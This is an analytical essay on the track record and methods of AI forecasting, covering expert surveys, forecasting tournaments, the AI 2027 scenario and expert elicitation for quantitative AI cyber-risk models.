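In 2024, the institute reported a test in which 21 AI experts and three superforecasters helped produce 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. By a similar measure, the average new question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. This is encouraging, but the measure is based on what eight people said would change their minds. They could be wrong about which events matter, and people don't always update as they said they would.

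Others have used conditional questions to work out in advance what a test result would mean. In a pilot for *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely rapid acceleration and large social effects would be, given several hypothetical evaluation results. Writing down the answers beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result later.

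A conditional probability doesn't establish what causes what. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated many of the risks under specific scenarios of AI progress, which the institute says lets it "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. The identification is only partial because a world with rapid progress may also have weaker regulation or a worse arms race, and some of the extra risk would come from those.

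### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario, is a month-by-month story about superhuman AI and a race between the US and China, with two endings. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published it in April 2025. They say they believe such AI may arrive soon and could kill everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly.

Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people. FutureSearch supplied independent forecasts, and the blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging. The exercises may have helped the authors notice implausible steps, and the outside forecasts were a check on their views. The rewrite made the story easier to picture, and so probably more believable.

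AI 2027 gave probabilities for when certain milestones would arrive, but not for the story as a whole. Its authors have said that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI to arrive, but that their median dates were later. They therefore thought events would probably happen later than in the story.

In early 2026 they graded its claims about 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as forecast, a figure they later revised, and judged most of the other claims to be on track. At that pace, a test score forecast to rise from 20 to 60 would have risen to 46.

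Few authors check a scenario this openly, and it is commendable. But a pace isn't a calibration score, because it compares events with a story rather than a probability. Suppose three people had each written *AI 2027* and given progress a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, respectively, of keeping up with it. When progress falls behind, their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, but the pace is 65% for all three.

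An average pace can also hide large errors. If half the measures moved at 130% of the forecast pace and the other half didn't move at all, the average would still be 65%.

Pace is more useful for revising dates. In the story, AI can do the work of the best programmers faster and more cheaply by March 2027, 23 months after publication. At a constant 65% of the forecast pace, that would take 35 months, until around March 2028. But in the story, AI also speeds up AI research as it improves, so an early delay doesn't have to stretch the later steps by the same factor.

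The authors also publish regular forecasts, which should eventually be easier to score. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. One of its milestones is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. The idea is clear, but no company is likely to face that choice, so an outsider would have to guess when the milestone had been reached.

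### What 2026 Looks Like

*AI 2027* got some of its credibility from an earlier scenario. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the near future. He described large companies building ever bigger language models, widespread enthusiasm for chatbots and, by 2026, AI assistants in everyday use. Much of it has held up well.

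Some of his other predictions were less accurate, and some are hard to grade. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025. In November 2022, Meta reported that its system Cicero had ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game in an online league. Whether his prediction was three years too late depends on who counts as an expert. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories, and people could disagree about how far that has happened.

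Kokotajlo called the story his "median future", but a whole story doesn't have a median the way a quantity such as the size of the largest model does. Since he gave no probabilities, we can't tell whether he was calibrated.

The story is still evidence of skill, because someone with no understanding of the field would have been unlikely to get so many things right. But many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers remember this story because its predictions turned out well. A fair assessment would therefore give more weight to what its author has predicted since becoming known for it than to the story itself.

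### The three futures in the LEAP survey

By contrast, almost all forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) are numerical. The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in June 2025 and plans to survey it monthly for at least three years, with five or six questions each time. In the first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues collected forecasts from 339 experts in computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

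Experts get $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy. The institute uses the Brier score for probabilities and squared error for single estimates. For quantiles, it uses a rule that penalizes misses unevenly. For example, a 25% quantile that is too high incurs three times the penalty of one that is too low by the same amount. All three are proper scoring rules, although large prizes for top performers could weaken the incentive to be honest.

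The experts who took part differed from the larger group invited. Among participants, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded a lot of work on AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% came from leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, which made no meaningful difference to the results. Weighting can't correct for differences the researchers didn't measure, such as how strongly someone felt about AI before being invited.

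One question in the first round described three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but it rarely solves hard problems in new ways.
- **Moderate progress:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and write publishable novels.
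- **Rapid progress:** AI matches or surpasses the best people. It compresses years of research into days, weeks or months and writes prize-worthy novels.

The survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, in December 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The report presented the average expert's answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, although the survey hadn't asked for the chance of either.

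### How 23% becomes 36%

A blogger who writes as titotal showed why the difference matters. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She also thinks that the panel's most common answer will be "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't. Her probability that the panel will pick "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

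If she instead expects the panel to be wrong 10% of the time in either direction, the answer is 28%. It equals her own 23% only if she trusts the panel completely.

The actual survey question asked for a share of the panel rather than a probability. In another example from titotal, an expert expects 49 of 57 panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 11 if it isn't. (The text gives 13 for the second number, but the results fit 11.) With squared-error scoring, her best answer is the average she expects, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11, or about 20 panelists, which is 35% of the panel.

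The same calculation also works backwards, from an expert's answer to her own probability. If an expert with those expectations answered 23%, her own probability of rapid progress would be about 6%. If she instead expected 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" when it was true and 5% when it wasn't, the same answer would put her probability at about 33%. The published figure could therefore be far above or far below what the experts believed.

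It's also unclear which question the panelists thought they were answering. The text with the three scenarios ran to more than three pages, and one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. If most panelists gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original report may have been roughly right by accident.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025) first raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, and also objected that the slow scenario already described fast progress. In that scenario, household robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, and AI makes songs as good as a major label's. Respondents had no option for less progress than that. Bouchard thought the scenario described something close to AGI, and worried that presenting it as the slow case would push all the answers upwards.

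A co-author of the report replied that a panelist who expected very little progress could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. A funder of the institute added that experts gave "slow" only 28%, so they can't have considered it a high bar. Bouchard correctly answered that one version of a question can't show whether its wording biased the result. To find out, the institute would have to give a second group a version with a slower option.

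The objection is stronger for robots than for software. Forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave AI an even chance of succeeding at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030. These are test tasks, not freelance jobs, but the expectation is clearly higher than "about half".

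The institute accepted the criticism of its wording, and by early December 2025 it had changed the report and its announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But it defended asking experts to predict the panel's votes, arguing that votes can be counted and there is no objective way to score a claim that progress was "rapid". Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that even an expert who will always say "rapid" can usefully predict her colleagues' answers. He also pointed out that other evidence supported each of the report's five main findings.

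These are fair reasons to include the question, but its answer still isn't a probability of rapid progress. titotal suggested asking experts for their own probability first, then for the panel's most common answer, and then for the share of the panel that would agree with them if they were right. Readers would learn what experts believe from the first answer, and the institute could score the other two.

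A later round of LEAP came closer to this. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and then for the year in which that will happen if it does. The median answers were 80% and 2050. The first answer is the probability of a yes-or-no event, though the event is still a judgment by the panel. The year applies only if the event happens, so someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at about 40%, not 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute described AGI in two ways in the same post, once as beating a 90th-percentile professional and once as beating the top human performance, so panelists in 2050 would need to know which description to vote on.

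### Scoring questions that never resolve

For some questions, a panel can't look up the answer or vote on it in time. Forecasters can't be rewarded after human extinction for having predicted it, and no one can observe how many people would have died under a policy that no government adopted. For such questions, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast.

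The idea is that a forecaster who expects the other group to work hard at finding the truth does best by looking for it herself. When Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that did resolve, its forecasts were about as accurate as those made under ordinary scoring, and more accurate than those of people who weren't rewarded for accuracy. Murphy and colleagues list it as one of the methods LEAP may use.

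Unlike a panel that votes in 2030, the two groups are scored before they can learn from events. If everyone makes the same mistake, everyone scores well. Suppose the true chance of an event is 20%, but all the forecasters except one say 2%. Under reciprocal scoring with squared error, the dissenter who says 20% gets a penalty of (0.20 − 0.02)² = 0.0324, and the others get none. If the organizer could score forecasts of many such events against the outcomes with the Brier score, the dissenter would beat the others by the same 0.0324 on average.

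A dissenter who expects this will also say 2%. The organizer then sees almost perfect agreement and loses the only sign that something was wrong. The loss is greatest when one person knows something the others don't, and organizers often recruit specialists for that kind of knowledge. Asking for private beliefs separately, without a reward, would at least record the disagreement. The organizer can also give the same people related questions that resolve within a year or two, and check whether the group tends to err in one direction.

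## How accurate expert and public forecasts of AI progress have been

One tournament has produced enough results to look for shared errors of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people, a mix of superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages and had incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Some of the 172 questions were about the next few years, and others were about risks up to 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the accuracy of the forecasts on those questions.

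### Four surprises about AI

Three of the resolved questions were about scores on AI tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows how likely each group had thought the actual outcomes were, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

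| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected much slower progress than occurred. If each figure is the chance they gave to progress at least as fast as what happened, a calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many unrelated questions. The experts' figures averaged about 25%, and the superforecasters' averaged about 10%.

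These four questions are closely related, however. Taken as one person's forecasts, the superforecasters' figures imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for this run of results if the outcomes were independent. If the outcomes were as strongly dependent as the figures allow, the chance rises to 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts' figures, the chances are 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. The higher chance in each pair is probably closer to the truth, because better language models raised all the scores. The participants last updated their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and anyone who misjudged the next three years of language models was likely to get all four questions wrong.

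So the four questions amount to little more than one test. Both groups did badly on it, and the superforecasters did worse. This is good evidence that both groups underestimated AI progress in this period, but it doesn't show how often their 90% forecasts come true in general.

Professional forecasters had already made the same mistake in a contest that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and that forecasters underestimated progress again in his follow-up contest for 2023. These results are not fully independent of the tournament's, since two of its four questions used the same tests. They also don't support a general preference for experts, because in Steinhardt's follow-up experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did.

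### Why the experts came out level overall

The tournament's experts tended to expect more technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The median expert also forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median superforecaster said 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

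Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If the resolved questions had included more about AI and fewer about climate technology, the experts might have been the more accurate group. Meng and colleagues found that experts underestimated progress in almost all the energy technologies they checked, so experts don't always overestimate progress in energy.

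Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 84th percentile. An analyst would have gained much more accuracy by combining forecasts than by choosing between experts and superforecasters.

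Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The group medians may have slightly outperformed the no-change algorithm, but there is no evidence that they beat the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. On a question about an unlikely event, the no-change algorithm gets a perfect score until the event occurs, and then it gets the worst possible one. Its success in a calm period is therefore a poor reason to use it to forecast disasters. It would also have done worse than the participants on the AI tests, where they underestimated improvement but still expected some.

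### Short-range accuracy and risks up to 2100

The tournament's experts and superforecasters disagreed strongly about the long run. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster puts it at 1%. Organizers had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would indicate whom to believe, but the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

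There could still be a relationship between skill and risk estimates, because noise in a score makes any real correlation look weaker. When Himmelstein and colleagues split a set of geopolitical questions in half, forecasters' accuracy on the two halves correlated at about 0.4. If the tournament's scores were that reliable, a true correlation of 0.2 would be measured as about 0.13 (0.2 × √0.4). With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. The tournament could easily have missed a modest relationship, though probably not a strong one.

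Superforecasters underestimated AI progress and may well underestimate the danger from AI too, but the first doesn't imply the second, because a person can expect rapid progress and also expect people to manage it safely. The near-zero correlations don't show that the two are unrelated, either. They are based on accuracy over all 38 questions, and four related AI questions are too few to rank individuals by their understanding of AI.

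Even a strong correlation between short-range accuracy and forecasts for 2100 would show only what good short-range forecasters believe, not whether they are right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a field with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

A few years later, a group that took rapid AI progress much more seriously forecast AI test results more accurately. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people forecast the coming year's AI progress in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Most of the forecasters found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or social media posts. About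 three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

The table includes the 80% ranges that some forecasters added to their forecasts. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and human experts score 1.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
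| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
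| Americans naming computers or technological advancement as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The medians were about right on the AI tests, except for Cybench. Some of this accuracy was luck. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, and it raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. People who answered before the announcement gave a median about 30% below the final score, and people who answered afterwards gave one about 10% above it. The combined median was almost perfect because the two errors cancelled. OSWorld was also a bigger miss than Epoch AI's original analysis suggests, because the outcome was 66.3% when Epoch AI called the forecast fairly close. (The share of ranges containing the OSWorld outcome may also predate the correction.)

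The forecasters did worse outside the tests. Revenue was almost twice what they expected, partly because the survey form gave an outdated starting value. The median forecast was 3.4 times that value. The same multiple of the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have been about $22 billion, so the outdated value may explain about 40% of the error. The rest came from revenue growing by a factor of 4.8 in a year, faster than almost anyone expected. The forecasters overestimated public concern, though Epoch AI suspects that many just picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

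The forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are little evidence of skill, and another weakness is that OpenAI decided the outcomes. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category.

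The ranges are the most direct evidence here on calibration in AI forecasting. On average over the seven questions, 77% of the 80% ranges contained the outcome, which is much better than the hit rates of the managers Russo and Schoemaker studied. But all the ranges for a question are checked against the same outcome, so they are not independent tests of calibration. If revenue had only tripled, for example, nearly all the revenue ranges might have contained the result. There were only seven outcomes, five of them test scores, and the people who chose to add a range may have been more careful than the rest.

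### Does a good year of forecasts support short timelines?

According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the forecasters' median date for human-level AI was 2030 and they were about right on the tests, which "naively" suggests that the world is on track for 2030.

The survey's own data undermine this. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast test scores about as accurately as people who expected it later, with the second group doing slightly better (p = 0.39). Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about how much those scores matter. Someone might expect AI to excel at short, tidy programming tasks and still think it will be decades before AI can run a research project. A year of accurate test-score forecasts can't settle that disagreement.

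The survey adds to the forecasting record of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo finished 41st out of 413, and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Jonas Vollmer finished 16th and 10th. These are good results, and the forecasts were made in advance. But the AI Futures Project lists only staff who agreed to appear by name, and one year with so few questions leaves plenty of room for luck. Relative to other participants, each of the three did worst on a question where he expected too much progress (RE-Bench for Kokotajlo and Larsen, SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer). Eli Lifland, another member of the group, decided how to resolve and score the questions, so he kept his own entry anonymous.

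### LEAP forecasts that events have overtaken

Most LEAP forecasts, including those on the three scenarios for 2030, will not resolve for years, but a few already look too low. In late 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

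This is a clear miss, but the test is a rough measure. A reader of the report noted that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, three different problems in all. A model that can solve 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 right about 5% of the time. The question was about the highest score, not typical ability, so each new model added another chance of such a lucky result, and the panelists should have allowed for that. They also disagreed widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

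Another example is the panel's forecasts of METR's "80% time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median forecast, and a further rise of half an hour by the end of the year would exceed the other two.

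The experts' short-term and long-term answers also fit together poorly. If the horizon grows from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December 2026, it doubles about every seven months. But the median expert's even-odds date for a horizon of eight hours was 2030, and growing from 3.4 to eight hours by then means doubling only about once every three years. Someone who held both views would expect progress to become about five times slower after 2026. Progress could slow for reasons such as a shortage of money or chips, and the two medians can come from different people. Many experts may also have extended the recent trend for the short question and relied on a general feeling about "2030" for the long one. The superforecasters' date was 2028, which implies a smaller slowdown, and the public's was 2037.

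Panelists have raised their forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, using a ten-level scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Forecasters may have to revise their estimates again. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that development at Anthropic, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. If that is right, forecasts that extend the old trend will again be too low. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check how well it supports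 METR's conclusion.

### Two questions, two answers 69 years apart

Surveys of AI researchers reach more people than these panels, but their main forecasts cannot yet be checked against outcomes. AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times, starting with 352 people in 2016. The fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but its responses date from December 2024.

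The surveys define human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is possible when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the years by which the researchers gave each milestone a 50% chance. The 2023 survey figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the 2024 survey figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio.

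| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, so the forecast date for automating all occupations shouldn't be later than the date for all tasks. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation comes later because it also requires companies to deploy the technology. That would explain a gap, but AI Impacts defines full automation by whether the machines could be built.

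AI Impacts randomly assigned each researcher to one question or the other, so the gap doesn't mean that any of them gave inconsistent answers. The two groups should also hold similar views, so the gap must come almost entirely from the questions. "Every occupation" may make people think of surgeons, judges and nursery teachers, and of what would be hard to automate about each, while "every task" may bring fewer obstacles to mind. AI Impacts says that the reason for the gap is unclear, and that differences in definition and framing may contribute.

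This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single date from the survey. A journalist could quote either 2042 or 2098 and be reporting what AI researchers think. Averaging the two would produce a date that neither group gave. The gap has shrunk, which could mean that researchers are becoming more consistent, but it is still 56 years.

### Smaller changes that also move the date

AI Impacts asks about each milestone in two forms. Some researchers give the year by which success has a certain probability, such as 50%, and others give the probability of success by a certain year. Someone with a settled opinion would imply the same probabilities either way, but Sarma and colleagues report that this kind of framing can move estimates by 10 to 15 years for a single definition. That is more than the five-year shift in the main date between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. AI Impacts can still compare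 surveys over time because it keeps using both forms.

A published date also depends partly on the analysts' method. Each researcher gives only three points, and Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a curve through them and then combine the curves. If three people's even-odds dates are 2035, 2045 and 2150, the median is 2045 and the average is 2077, and neither is a mistake.

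Many of the answers look like rough guesses. In the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median researcher gave full automation of labor a 10% chance of being possible within 50 years, a 50% chance within 100 and a 90% chance within 200.

Round numbers can also exaggerate changes in estimates of risk. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 2024 respondents answered 10% or more. If one or two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%, perhaps to 5%. The average, 18%, is less sensitive to such small changes but gives more weight to extreme answers.

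The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, so the respondents may not represent everyone invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes a good case that the 2023 risk figure isn't explained by worried researchers being more likely to respond. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5%. The 2024 sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, since these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. That could make the forecast dates too late if company researchers expect faster progress. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

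### What remains unresolved

The researchers' even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier in all three revisions, from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024. If forecasters use the available evidence well, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise next, so a long run of revisions in one direction is a sign that they react too slowly. Three is a short run, though, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. An older survey also breaks the pattern. In 2012 and 2013, the experts in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gave even odds for around 2040 to 2050, about the same as researchers did in 2024. The surveys reached different kinds of people, so it's hard to say whether opinion in the field moved later and then earlier again or whether the first group was just more optimistic.

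None of these dates has arrived, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. The short-range results can't show whether the long-range forecasts are accurate, because forecasters who underestimated test scores in 2022 may also be underestimating how soon AI will do most jobs, or they may be right that tests are easier for AI than jobs.

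New surveys keep adding forecasts, but some can't be scored. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Because these figures are shares of people rather than probabilities, someone who thinks the chance is 51% counts the same as someone who is certain, and the outcome in 2030 will be weak evidence of how well calibrated either group was. The staff know more about the technology than most people do, and they also have a stake in it.

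Public warnings are often even harder to score. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as saying in autumn 2026 that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. The warning has a clear deadline, but it can't be scored because "a reasonable chance" isn't a numerical probability.

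The tournament's next questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the experts' logarithmic score will be 2.4 and the superforecasters' 4.6, where lower is better. If he hasn't, the scores will be 0.09 and 0.01. The result will show which group gave the better forecast, though it depends on one man's opinion of what counts as AGI.

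## Expert elicitation in AI risk assessment

A risk assessor with a perfect forecast of AI test scores would still face the harder task of estimating how much harm an AI with a given score would cause. Most AI companies don't estimate this harm. Their safety frameworks set a level of dangerous capability and the precautions that apply once a model reaches it. Researchers at SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, want to estimate the harm, using expert elicitation for the numbers that nobody can measure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out their method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The same core team wrote both papers.

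### From a scenario to a yearly loss

The method has six steps:

1. The modellers choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack.
2. They split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. They estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from past incidents and published statistics. This is the baseline.
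4. They choose an AI test that requires similar skills and rank its tasks by difficulty.
5. Experts estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. A computer fits a probability distribution to each answer and combines them by simulation.

In step 5, the experts use the four-step question and the IDEA protocol. The workload is heavy because each expert may have to supply 400 numbers for the ransomware model. The model has ten factors, since the chance of success is split into several parts, and each factor needs four numbers at each of five levels of difficulty, over two rounds.

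The questions refer to a level of capability rather than a year, so the experts don't have to predict how fast AI will improve, which other forecasters have often got wrong. But the estimates only go up to the hardest task on the test, so they can't account for further progress once AI can solve every task. On Cybench, one of the two tests in the cyber study, leading models went from solving about 20% of the tasks in early 2025 to more than half by October.

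In step 6, each run of the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Many runs give a range of yearly losses. Sampling the experts this way amounts to averaging their probabilities, not their quantiles.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether the specialists who review the baselines actually check them. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring, but they tested only one person. A reviewer may also find it easier to spot an invented number than an honest mistake that most people in his field would make.

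### What narrow ranges do to the total

Suppose an expert thinks that 40 groups each make five attempts a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs $2 million. Multiplying these gives a loss of $20 million a year. Her 90% range for each factor runs from half her best guess to double it, but she is modestly overconfident, and the range should have run from a third to triple. If uncertainty about each factor follows a bell curve on a scale where halving and doubling are equal steps, her 90% ranges will contain the true value about 70% of the time.

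| Ranges for the four factors | 90% range for the yearly loss | Average loss | Chance of losing over $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half to double, as she stated | $5 million to $80 million | $29 million | 3% |
| A third to triple | $2.2 million to $180 million | $49 million | 11% |
| A third to triple, with errors correlated at 0.5 | $0.6 million to $645 million | $186 million | 22% |

The top of her range is too low by a third for each factor and by more than half for the total. The average loss is also too low, even though her best guesses are the same in every row. Wider ranges raise the average because a loss can exceed the best guess by hundreds of millions of dollars but fall short of it by only $20 million. Experts' overconfidence alone can therefore make a model understate expected damage.

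The bottom row is probably the most realistic. An expert who underestimates how useful AI is to criminals will tend to give low numbers for all four factors. If her errors have a correlation of 0.5, her 90% range for the total will contain the truth only 49% of the time. The simulation doesn't account for this correlation because it draws each of her factors separately. Disagreement between experts widens the final range and makes up for some of the lost coverage, but it doesn't help with an error they all share.

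Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts, and report that most current models simply assume independent factors. Asking about the correlations would be laborious, since ten factors form 45 pairs. (Malcolm Murray, who led both SaferAI papers, is also one of the co-authors here, so some of this is self-criticism.)

### Nine experts on ransomware

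Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI in the question became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. The experts may know less about the quantities, but the two scales also allow different amounts of disagreement. If everyone thinks an attack step has at least a 50% chance of success, no two answers can differ by more than a factor of two, while estimates of the number of criminals can easily differ by a factor of twenty.

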